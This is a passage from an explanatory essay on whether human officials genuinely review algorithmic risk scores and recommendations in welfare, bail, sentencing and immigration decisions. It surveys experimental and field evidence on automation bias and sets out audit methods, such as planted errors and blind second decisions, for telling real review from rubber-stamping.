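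At the other end, people could still decide criminal guilt and punishment under both views. The jury trial is Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's central example, and Huq's argument doesn't require a state to automate decisions that machines make worse. Public perception may be another reason for caution. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* discusses research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI ones. That could change with familiarity, but for now losing parties may be less willing to accept an AI judge's rulings.

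Disability assessments, asylum claims and sanctions for missed appointments lie in between. Before choosing whether to automate them, an agency could give the same 200 files to two careful officials, who would work separately and without software, then discuss the cases on which they differ. If one of them usually says "I missed that", the disagreements were oversights, and software would probably reduce them. If they still disagree after an hour, they disagree about what counts as a good reason. Measuring accuracy can't resolve that, so the agency should give those cases to a person who hears the claimant and never sees a score from the software.

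## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Researchers can plant errors in a laboratory and measure how often reviewers catch them. Studying a working office takes some luck, such as a software fault that is discovered later, or a court that agrees to show judges a score in only half of their cases.

### Students, gauges and risk scores

Some early experiments were about cockpits. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study in which students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some of them also had a computer that warned of problems and was usually right. When the computer missed a problem, these students responded to it 59% of the time, while students without the computer responded to the same problems 97% of the time. Many students with the computer also followed its wrong advice when the gauges contradicted it, although they had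 learned in training that the gauges were reliable.

Anyone in the simulation could find the right answer by looking at the gauges, but officials who predict how people will behave have no similar way to check. In 2019 Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen gave people recruited online short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked them to predict who would miss court or be arrested again. People who saw a risk score predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the score alone. They also used the score in a way that raised their estimates more for Black defendants.

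These results are a warning, but they are weak evidence about how officials review decisions. The participants had no training in the job and saw only a few lines of text about each case, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone.

### A faulty score in Pittsburgh

Screeners at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide whether a call should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, computed from public records, for the risk that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the screen marks the investigation as mandatory, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

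Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. Screeners had therefore seen wrong scores in some cases, though most were close to the correct ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The error gave them a rare opportunity, because no ethics board would let researchers corrupt such scores on purpose.

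Screeners clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among calls that the correct score would have marked as mandatory to investigate, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also noticed when a score was too low. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones and for 15% of the others. Even where the predicted risk of removal was more than 12 points too low, screeners investigated as often as if the screen had displayed an instruction to investigate.

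The reviewers did less well when the score was too high. Across most of the range, they investigated overestimated families about as often as families with a correct score. They pushed back only at the top, where they investigated 66% of all cases shown as mandatory and 57% of those that the correct score would not have made mandatory. This is only slightly better than following the score blindly.

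The screeners may have corrected underestimates more readily than overestimates because a missed case of abuse can end in a child's death, while an unnecessary investigation upsets a family and rarely makes the news. An official who reviews fraud flags is mostly looking for overestimates, the error the screeners were worse at correcting.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did well because they could still hear the call and open the underlying records, which contained the correct figures, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. A newcomer who has always worked with the score may be less skilled at reading the raw records.

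The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model would have computed with correct data, so it can't show whether screeners notice when the model itself is wrong, for example because families who use public services leave more records for it to count. Departing from the correct score also isn't always a mistake, since screeners were supposed to consider several other things too.

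### Bail judges in Wisconsin and Utah

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to a randomised trial, which can separate the effect of a score from other influences. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a person's age and criminal record to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation to either release the person on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived and calculated the score for every case, but gave it to judges in only some cases, chosen essentially at random.

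A judge in this position can mistakenly release somebody who then misses court or offends, or demand cash from somebody who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can directly observe the second mistake, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares how often judges make it with and without the score. Cases were randomly assigned to come with a score or not, so roughly the same proportion of people in each group would have behaved well. Suppose that judges without the score release 480 well-behaved people in every thousand cases, and judges with it release 500. The judges with the score have then made about 20 fewer unnecessary demands for cash per thousand cases, however many well-behaved people there were in total.

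In the trial's 1,891 cases, seeing the score made no significant difference to the judges' error rate, though it did change some decisions. Judges who hadn't seen the recommendation departed from it in 30% of cases, compared with just under 25% for judges who had, a difference of about one case in eighteen. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at the cases in which judges went against the recommendation, and found no reliable sign that seeing it had helped judges choose the right recommendations to reject.

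Following the score every time would have been worse, because it was harsher than the judges and would have led to more unnecessary demands for cash. How much this matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake is thought to be. On the trial's figures, someone who thinks an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date should prefer the judges to the score alone. When the comparison is with a violent crime instead of a missed court date, the threshold is only 0.35. The team tried every weighting from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the score.

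The researchers also used Llama 3, an open language model, to decide the same cases from the score's inputs. Its decisions, too, were harsher and less accurate than the judges'. Llama 3 is now so old that this result is weak evidence about current models. The trial figures are interim, cover about 40% of the cases enrolled, and come from one county.

A sister trial in four Utah counties covered 9,855 cases, and its judges had much less information. They decided from the charges, a short sworn statement by the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they looked up, with no hearing and no lawyers. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that these judges were far harsher than the score. Based on their figures, when the PSA recommended release, judges demanded cash about 80% of the time if they couldn't see the recommendation and about 72% of the time if they could.

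In Utah, officials who overrode the software usually did so to the defendant's disadvantage, while in Wisconsin they usually did so to the defendant's benefit. The same tool moved judges towards its advice by about six percentage points in both states. Whether human review softens a machine's decisions therefore depends on whether the reviewers are more lenient than the machine.

The Utah judges may have noticed risks in the files that the PSA missed. Among people the PSA would have released, those given cash bail were rearrested more often than those judges released without it (14.0% against 9.8% in cases where judges hadn't seen the score). But the comparison is unadjusted, and cash bail may itself change what people do afterwards. Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score measures the wrong thing anyway, because it predicts what will happen if a judge releases someone, not how much cash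 bail would change that outcome. Someone who would offend either way can have the same score as someone whom cash bail would deter.

### The one judge in ten

In one large American city, a few bail judges were very good at reviewing an algorithm's recommendations, though the average didn't show it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges there and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and details that the algorithm didn't use. They could overrule the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18% of cases.

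A lenient judge will see more released defendants get into trouble than a strict one, even if both assess people equally well. To remove that difference, the study compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants in 100, the study compares them with the 80 the algorithm ranked safest. The judge had jailed some of those 80, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But judges rotated through shifts, so defendants were assigned to them largely by chance, and the most lenient judges released almost everybody with a low risk score. Their cases give a good estimate of how such defendants behave when free.

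On this measure, judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% or so beat it, and their decisions were fairer as well as more accurate. Nearly 70% of judges chose which cases to override no better than chance.

The good judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The good judges were no more experienced than the others and didn't differ in politics or demographics, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.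 Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for similar-looking defendants.

This evidence supports both sides of the dispute about official review. A court that abolished overrides would reduce misconduct at the same release rate, but it would lose the contribution of its best judges. It can't easily keep overrides for those judges alone, because the estimates show that about one judge in ten is better than the algorithm but are too imprecise to identify which ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges what the best ones look at, which sounds sensible but hasn't been tested.

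The judges did better than the score in the Wisconsin trial, but that need not contradict the city study, because the two measure different things. The score did worse in Wisconsin because it recommended cash bail too often, which the trial counts as error. The city study holds each judge's release rate fixed and compares only how well the judges and the score rank defendants. A score can rank people well and still have its threshold in the wrong place. An agency with that problem should move the threshold, which doesn't require a reviewer in every case.

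### When an override has another purpose

Virginia has given judges risk scores at sentencing since the early 2000s. For nonviolent felonies, the aim was to keep the people least likely to reoffend out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared nearly identical defendants just either side of the cutoff for a lenient recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore responded to the scores, but they followed fewer than half of the lenient recommendations.

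Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, and total incarceration for nonviolent offences stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges identify dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age is much of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. The judges were overruling the tool here because they had aims other than predicting crime, and a study that scored them only on prediction would have counted these departures as errors. In the final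 version of the article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the departures as systematic and suggestive of other objectives.

They suspect that earlier research overstated judges' mistakes for this reason, and that bail judges are also reluctant to jail teenagers, which would be a problem for the city study. The study responds that the law there lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the results are similar within groups of the same age, race and severity of charge. The second point is stronger, because if mercy for the young explained the judges' poor record, they should have done much better when the comparison was among people of the same age.

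Across Virginia, Black and white defendants fared much as before, but the gap between them widened in the courts that responded most to the tool. This was partly because judges were more likely to use their discretion to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score.

Recommendations do more than inform people. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. The likely reason is that a judge who releases someone on the software's advice can point to that advice if the decision goes wrong. Judges in Virginia similarly told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone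 who wouldn't have. The state's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences for high scores, yet sentences fell overall, perhaps because judges could use a low score to justify leniency.

### Stereotypes and biased advice

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The case raises the fear that officials will accept a biased recommendation because it matches what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants received a prediction about people's performance at work, which they could follow or ignore. Some believed it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert.

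The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that participants trusted the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904, found the same, but participants followed the advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third repeated the test on 1,345 civil servants and found no stereotype effect.

The experiment with civil servants is the one that did not find that people follow algorithms selectively, although this work is often cited as showing that civil servants do. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this may be because they ran it shortly after the scandal, when Dutch officials were unusually alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may return as memories fade. Officials may also be better than the public at avoiding selective use, or they may have given the answer they knew was expected of them.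 Because the exercise was hypothetical, it can't distinguish between these explanations.

An experiment published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025 is less reassuring. Recruitment and lending professionals from Germany and Italy followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones. Those who worked with a system built to be fair made choices less biased by gender than those who used the ordinary system, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected the result and undid part of the benefit.

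The participants were private-sector staff making choices in an experiment, but reviewers in a benefits office would face a similar difficulty because discrimination rarely shows in a single file. A reviewer who sees one rejected woman with a middling record cannot know that the software would have accepted a man with the same record unless someone compares many cases.

### Explanations

Many proposals for better review start by requiring software to give reasons for its recommendations. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, summarises three studies on when this helps. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In 2023 Chen and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, traced the problem to a common form of explanation that shows how much each factor contributed to the result.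 It looks precise but gives the reader nothing to check. Explanations that showed similar past examples improved people's decisions.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in 2025. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People were better at telling the two apart when the answer gave a source they could check, or when they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

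A benefits official gains more from a link to the bank record than from a chart showing that "savings" contributed 60% to a flag. The Allegheny tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of inputs might have exposed the ones wrongly recorded as zero, but might also have led screeners to think they didn't need to open the original records.

### Deciding first

The redesigned benefits desk had officials record a provisional decision before seeing the software's output. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) describes the aim as getting people to reflect more on the recommendation.

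The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos with 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to get it. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking.

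This is decent evidence that the order of steps matters, but the participants were only choosing ingredients for a few minutes. An official on the sixtieth case of the day could easily type "stop payment" without reading anything, then press the button to see the software's recommendation. The participants' dislike of the screen also matters, because people look for ways around a screen that annoys them.

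Deciding before seeing the recommendation protects whatever knowledge reviewers have but doesn't add to it. The Wisconsin trial gives a rough idea of how much this could matter in a real court. Seeing the recommendation reduced judges' disagreements with it by a little under a fifth. Judges might have kept some of those disagreements if they had decided first, but accuracy was about the same with and without the score, so it isn't clear that keeping them would have led to better decisions.

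### Training, second reviewers and scrutiny

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka's group also tested training by teaching some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. Those participants followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many problems that the computer had failed to report. People who have been warned can check the alerts they see, but when the computer misses a problem, there is no alert to prompt a check.

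The same experiment compared people working alone with people working in pairs, and the pairs did no better. This should worry any agency that relies on a second official to sign off on decisions, but it applies less when the two officials decide separately, because the pairs in the experiment watched the same display together.

More recent training has also disappointed. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues published a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in some of the advice, and that group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. The course didn't prevent this drop, but the trial included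 no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced it.

Making people answer for their decisions seems a natural complement to training, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite laboratory research in which it reduced automation bias. Outside the laboratory, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that American bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct barely changed either time. The judges answered to voters, who would notice a crime by someone a judge had released but would never hear about someone jailed needlessly. Accountability to a body that looked at both kinds of mistake might work better.

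### Drafts written by language models

Most of this research is about scores, but officials increasingly receive text, which can contain false statements or leave out important facts. The flight experiments suggest that omissions are harder to notice.

The Home Office's pilot of asylum interview summaries provides almost no evidence on whether officials catch such errors, because specialists removed the inaccurate summaries first. Posner and Saran compared language models with judges, but didn't ask judges to review what the models had written.

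A better trial wouldn't be difficult to run on closed cases. Forty caseworkers could each review 25 drafts, five of which leave out a fact that should change the result, while another forty decide the same cases from the original files. The 200 planted omissions would be enough to estimate the detection rate to within about seven percentage points, or somewhat less precisely because some caseworkers are more careful than others. People also miss facts in original files, so the drafts do harm only if the first group misses more of these facts than the second.

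### Why the results conflict

Much of the difference between these results comes from what information the reviewers had. Allegheny's screeners had the phone call and the correct records, which the faulty score did not reflect. Green and Chen's participants had little beyond what the score already used, so their disagreements with it mostly added noise. The city's bail judges all received the same report, but only a few used the extra details well. Reviewers need information the machine lacks to improve on its decisions, but many who have it will still make those decisions worse.

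It also matters whether an error is visible in the individual case. If a database says a family has no history and the next screen shows one, a careful reviewer can see the error. A wrong bail score looks the same as a right one in a single case, because a defendant with a 20% risk of missing court usually turns up but sometimes doesn't. When Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia's tool, their own predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, even under ideal conditions. A judge can't reliably catch a wrong prediction of this kind, however long they spend with the file. Agencies should therefore expect officials to be much less successful at correcting predictions than at correcting facts.

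Agencies neglect feedback more than any other factor. A bail judge hears when a released defendant commits a crime, but never hears about the jailed defendant who would have come to court on time. Judges can learn the wrong lesson from this. In the city study, after handling a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The stronger judges reacted much less.

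Child-welfare screeners are slightly better placed to learn of their mistakes, because a social worker visits each family they send for investigation and the county can tell them what the visit found. The county has no such findings for the families they don't send. Benefits officials are in the worst position, because many wrongly refused claimants never appeal and news of a successful appeal may go to a different office. An official could refuse the same kind of valid claim for ten years with no reason to suspect a mistake.

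## How to tell a real review from a rubber stamp

An agency that wants to know whether its officials catch the software's mistakes has to look for the mistakes they missed. It is much easier to count how often officials changed the result, which the software already records, or to ask whether anyone checks. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. Someone who glances at a score before clicking "confirm" could truthfully say they check the outputs, and so could someone who reads the whole file.

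### Records from Poland, Spain and the UK

Staff in Poland's job centres changed a person's computed category, or profile, in just under 1% of cases, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the rate below 4%, citing *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022). Both figures may be right, since the lower one covers only the system's early period.

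The profile depended on 24 questions. The software took eight answers from its own records, and a caseworker entered the other sixteen during an interview. A formula that the ministry kept secret turned the answers into points and the points into a profile. People in the third profile lost access to nearly all the regular job programmes. A caseworker had to give reasons for changing the profile, but not for accepting it.

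Staff rarely disagreed with the software, even though 44% of job centres in the government's own evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate of disagreement mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of what supervisors would do if somebody later questioned a decision.

The count also missed some disagreement. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018), counsellors described a question about obstacles to finding work. Its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless clients if she thought the real obstacle was the lack of an address. Caseworkers sometimes chose answers to influence the profile. An official who does this has overruled the computer but is counted in the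 statistics as agreeing with it.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for domestic violence will attack the woman again. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the computed risk level in about 95% of cases, and in 2024 the *New York Times* attributed the same figure to Spanish officials. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, so the changes in the other 5% can only correct levels that were too low. In Catalonia's prisons, a tool called RisCanvi rates inmates on risks such as violent reoffending, and the ratings inform decisions about leave and parole. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff had changed 3.2% of the ratings. Both figures are secondhand and best treated as approximate. Officials also fill in the questionnaires behind both tools, so they can act on a disagreement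 through their answers without recording an override.

The evidence on the UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) concerns the design of its screen, not how often officials accept its recommendations. IPIC recommends which immigration cases officials should deal with next and what to do about them, and its recommendations inform decisions on detention and removal. On 18 August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained about IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office, relying partly on the Home Office's own training manuals. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, caseworkers had to justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they had longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance. Those time limits are the wrong way round if accepting a recommendation can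 lead to someone's detention.

Under the manuals, an official accepts a recommendation by clicking one button and then confirming that they have updated the Home Office's other systems, according to a press report carried by Asian Lite (2024). The Home Office declined to say whether this favoured acceptance, but stressed that a caseworker reviewed every recommendation and had to weigh it on its merits. Both accounts could be accurate, since caseworkers who are required to weigh each case may still lack the time to do so. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* points to targets and backlogs as further reasons to accept. The ICO doesn't appear to have ruled on the complaint. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists IPIC among the immigration tools that the government is testing or using.

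### Why a low override rate proves little alone

Reviewers of accurate software have little to change, so the Polish rate could in principle describe excellent staff supervising an excellent tool.

If the tool's error rate is also known, the override rate limits the share of errors that officials could have corrected. They can't have corrected more errors than the number of decisions they changed, so that share can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If one profile in five was wrong and staff changed 4%, they corrected at most a fifth of the errors. In Michigan, a later review found that most of the unemployment software's fraud findings were wrong, so an override rate of a few per cent would have meant that staff left most of the errors uncorrected.

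Nobody can do this calculation for Poland, because it is unclear what a correct profile would have been. The law called for help suited to each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found in internal documents that the ministry had tuned its formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. The ministry later quietly changed the split to 15–70–15. It expected the change to affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people, so this one decision probably changed the profiles of a larger share of people than all the caseworkers' corrections did.

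A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. Take an office that handles 10,000 cases with software that is wrong in 5% of them, or 500. The reviewers have a detection rate of 20%, so they correct 100 errors. They also wrongly change 2% of the 9,500 correct outputs, which creates 190 new errors. The office ends up with 590 errors instead of 500, at an override rate of 2.9%. A second office with the same software and the same override rate could be doing very well:

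| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 100 | 250 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 190 | 40 |
| Override rate | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Errors after review | 590 | 290 |

### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Review corrects *e·d* of all cases and spoils (1−*e*)*·f* of them, so it reduces the number of errors only if

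*e·d* > (1−*e*)*·f*

In the first office, the left side is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1% of cases, and the right side is 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9%. With that error rate and detection rate, review helps only if *f* is below about 1.05%. The limit is low because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so changing even a small share of them introduces many errors.

As software improves, reviewers can wrongly change fewer correct outputs before they add more errors than they fix. If the software's error rate falls to 1% and reviewers still catch a fifth of the errors, that limit is about 0.2% of correct outputs. An agency that installs a better model and keeps the same review desk may find that its reviewers, who used to reduce errors overall, now increase them.

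The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, though they often aren't. If the 100 corrected errors would each have left a family without rent money, and the 190 new ones are small overpayments, the first office's review may well be worth having. The review prevents as much harm as it causes if the average error it corrects is 1.9 times as harmful as the average error it creates. The formula also assumes that changing a wrong output makes it right. With three profiles, as in Poland, an official could replace one wrong profile with another.

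### Planted errors

To find *d*, an agency can put wrong outputs into the queue on purpose and count how many the reviewers correct. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using equipment that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. A benefits office could use copies of closed cases, so that no claimant loses money when a reviewer misses an error.

Sixty planted errors are enough to show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. Someone who catches 5% of errors has only a 4.6% chance of missing all sixty (0.95 to the power of 60), so a reviewer who misses them all probably has a true detection rate below 5%. Sixty is too few to measure the rate precisely, since a reviewer who catches twelve could have a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 32%.

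To measure *f*, the office also needs cases in which it knows the output is right, and it needs more of these than planted errors. Reviewers would have to check about 285 correct outputs and change none of them before the office could be reasonably confident that *f* was below 1.05%.

An agency that wants a flattering result can plant obvious errors, such as a claimant born in 2090, or tell staff when the test is coming. It can also plant so many errors that reviewers become unusually alert, because people search harder for things they find often. An outside auditor can prevent most of this by writing the errors, modelling them on mistakes that claimants have exposed on appeal, and spreading them thinly over several months. Someone inside the agency has to insert the errors, so the test can't be completely secret, but that person needn't be the manager of the team being tested.

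This test works better for facts than for predictions, because a reviewer can't tell from a single case whether a forecast is wrong. To test the review of predictions, an auditor could plant a wrong input, such as by deleting an old conviction from a copy of the file, and check whether staff notice that the resulting score is too low. In Allegheny County, a faulty database accidentally gave screeners scores based on wrong inputs.

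### Blind second decisions

When the correct decision isn't known, a second official can decide the same case without seeing the software's output or the first official's decision. If reviewers who see the output agree with it in 97% of cases, but officials who hadn't seen it would have agreed in only 85%, the reviewers are probably following the software. The Wisconsin bail trial similarly compared judges who had seen the recommendation with judges who hadn't.

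A gap like that doesn't establish who is right. Careful officials also disagree with each other, and the office should measure how often by having two officials decide some of the same cases, each without seeing any other decision. It can then send disputed files to a panel that isn't told where each decision came from. This is expensive, and the panel may also split on questions of judgement.

The easiest way to spoil the test is to use second officials who can infer the software's output. If an office receives only flagged cases, everyone there knows the software flagged them. An agency could also choose simple cases on which anyone would agree. The auditor should therefore draw the sample at random, mix in unflagged cases, and remove traces of the output from the files.

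### Time per case

Computer logs can sometimes prove that a review wasn't careful, though they can't prove that it was. For example, an official who spent forty seconds on a case with a 50-page interview transcript didn't read the transcript.

An average review time can hide large differences between cases. An office that reports an average of ten minutes per case may be spending one minute on each of nine cases and an hour and a half on the tenth. That could be sensible if the tenth case is the hard one, but you can't tell that from the average.

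Time is also the easiest of these measures to fake. Officials can leave a file open while they do something else, and a manager can have the "confirm" button disabled for the first two minutes. An auditor with the raw logs can check which documents the official opened and whether suspiciously many decisions come just after the button becomes active. To judge what is too fast, the auditor can compare these times with those of careful officials, which the agency also needs to set a fair caseload. Managers shouldn't use the logs to discipline slow staff, because officials will then rush their reviews.

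### Auditing the agreements

An agency that checks only its overrides will miss the errors that officials approved. In the first office, officials agreed with the software 9,710 times, and 400 of those agreements were wrong.

An auditor who re-examined a random 300 agreements would expect to find about twelve errors, or roughly 390 in the whole set. Re-examining 100 of the 290 overrides would show about 34 to be right, or roughly 100 in all. The auditor would then estimate that reviewers had caught 100 of 490 errors, very close to the true detection rate of 20%. The auditor can also use the same work to estimate the machine's error rate and *f*, which gives every number in the formula without planting anything. But with samples of this size, the estimated detection rate could easily fall anywhere between about 13% and 31%.

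Whether an audit can detect rubber-stamping depends largely on who decides what counts as an error. A colleague who sees the system's output and the official's decision before opening the file is subject to the same bias as the official. If the agency asks its checkers only whether the official completed every step, a rubber-stamped case can pass. Outside auditors should reach their own decision from the original evidence before seeing the output or the official's decision. In some cases they should also phone the claimant, because the records behind a wrong decision can look in order.

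### Reversals on appeal

Reversals on appeal are useful because someone outside the review desk has decided that the original result was wrong, often after hearing from the person affected. But they cover only people who appeal, and sometimes nobody can. Unemployed Poles had no administrative way to appeal their profile, so a count of successful appeals would not have revealed any problems.

Errors can also go uncounted inside an agency. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a border watch-list system that replaced an older one on 2 October 2024. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), staff sent 87 correction requests in the first ten days to a team that could no longer correct the records. The Home Office had no dedicated system for reporting inaccuracies, and it had told staff to leave personal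 information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to tell which record needed correcting. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors at all because they didn't know how, so a low count of reported errors from that period would have been very weak evidence that the records were accurate.

An agency can improve its appeal figures by conceding strong appeals just before the hearing, so that they don't count as defeats. It can also blame reversals on "new evidence". An auditor should count the concessions and ask whether the reviewer could have got the new evidence with a phone call. Comparing appealed cases with the random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the automated decision also helps. If the same mistake appears in both, it almost certainly affects people who never appealed.

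### Getting access

An auditor can often detect gaming of one measure by checking another. Temporarily greying out the approval button increases the time per case but not the detection rate, and conceding appeals doesn't reduce the number of errors in a random sample. An auditor who uses several measures and doesn't announce in advance which cases will count is therefore hard to fool for long.

The auditor needs the logs, the files and the right to choose the sample, and agencies don't give these up readily. Privacy International spent a year on freedom of information requests and complained to the ICO before the Home Office disclosed how IPIC works. When the ICO ruled on a request for IPIC documents, it accepted that the Home Office could lawfully withhold the passages that were still redacted. The ICO can also carry out audits itself, but it is under strain. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator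 slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the ICO has been threatened with legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of complaints.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, examined profiling as part of a general review of the job centres, without needing a complaint, and found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Courts could give agencies a reason to cooperate with such bodies. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American judges defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards, though this would also give agencies more reason to fake an audit.

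Workload is a weaker excuse than secrecy for not checking reviewers' decisions. At half an hour per case, re-examining 300 cases where the reviewer agreed with the system and 100 where the reviewer overrode it takes 200 hours, or 4% of the time needed to decide all 10,000 cases by hand.

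## Whether the law recognises a nominal review

Many legal protections apply only if no human made the decision, so judges may have to work out whether a human really made it. An auditor with the logs and a random sample of files can estimate how many errors reviewers miss, but a court usually has only one case, an official's signature and the agency's account of how its staff work.

One such protection is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists four conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on the processing of personal data, the processing must be automated, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. An agency can avoid the whole article by showing that any one condition is not met,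 and "solely" is the easiest to contest.

### Ways around "solely"

The crudest way to present an automated decision as a human one is to add an official's approval. Software refuses a claim, an official clicks "confirm", and the agency reports that an official decided. An agency can also leave the process unchanged but call the software's refusal a "recommendation to refuse". Its lawyers can then argue that the software never decided anything, even if officials follow every recommendation.

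An automated early stage that settles the later one is harder to spot. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 1,000 places in a housing scheme. Software ranks them and sends the top 2,000 to officials, who read each file properly and choose 1,000. The agency can prove that a human made every award. But the software alone turned down the other 8,000 people, and careful review by the officials couldn't have helped them.

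Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine processes like this one and find five complications for Article 22. Two apply directly to the housing scheme. Automation rules out most outcomes before a human is involved, and looking only at the last step hides the importance of the earlier ones. It is also unclear whether "the decision" is the ranking, the cutoff or the final letter.

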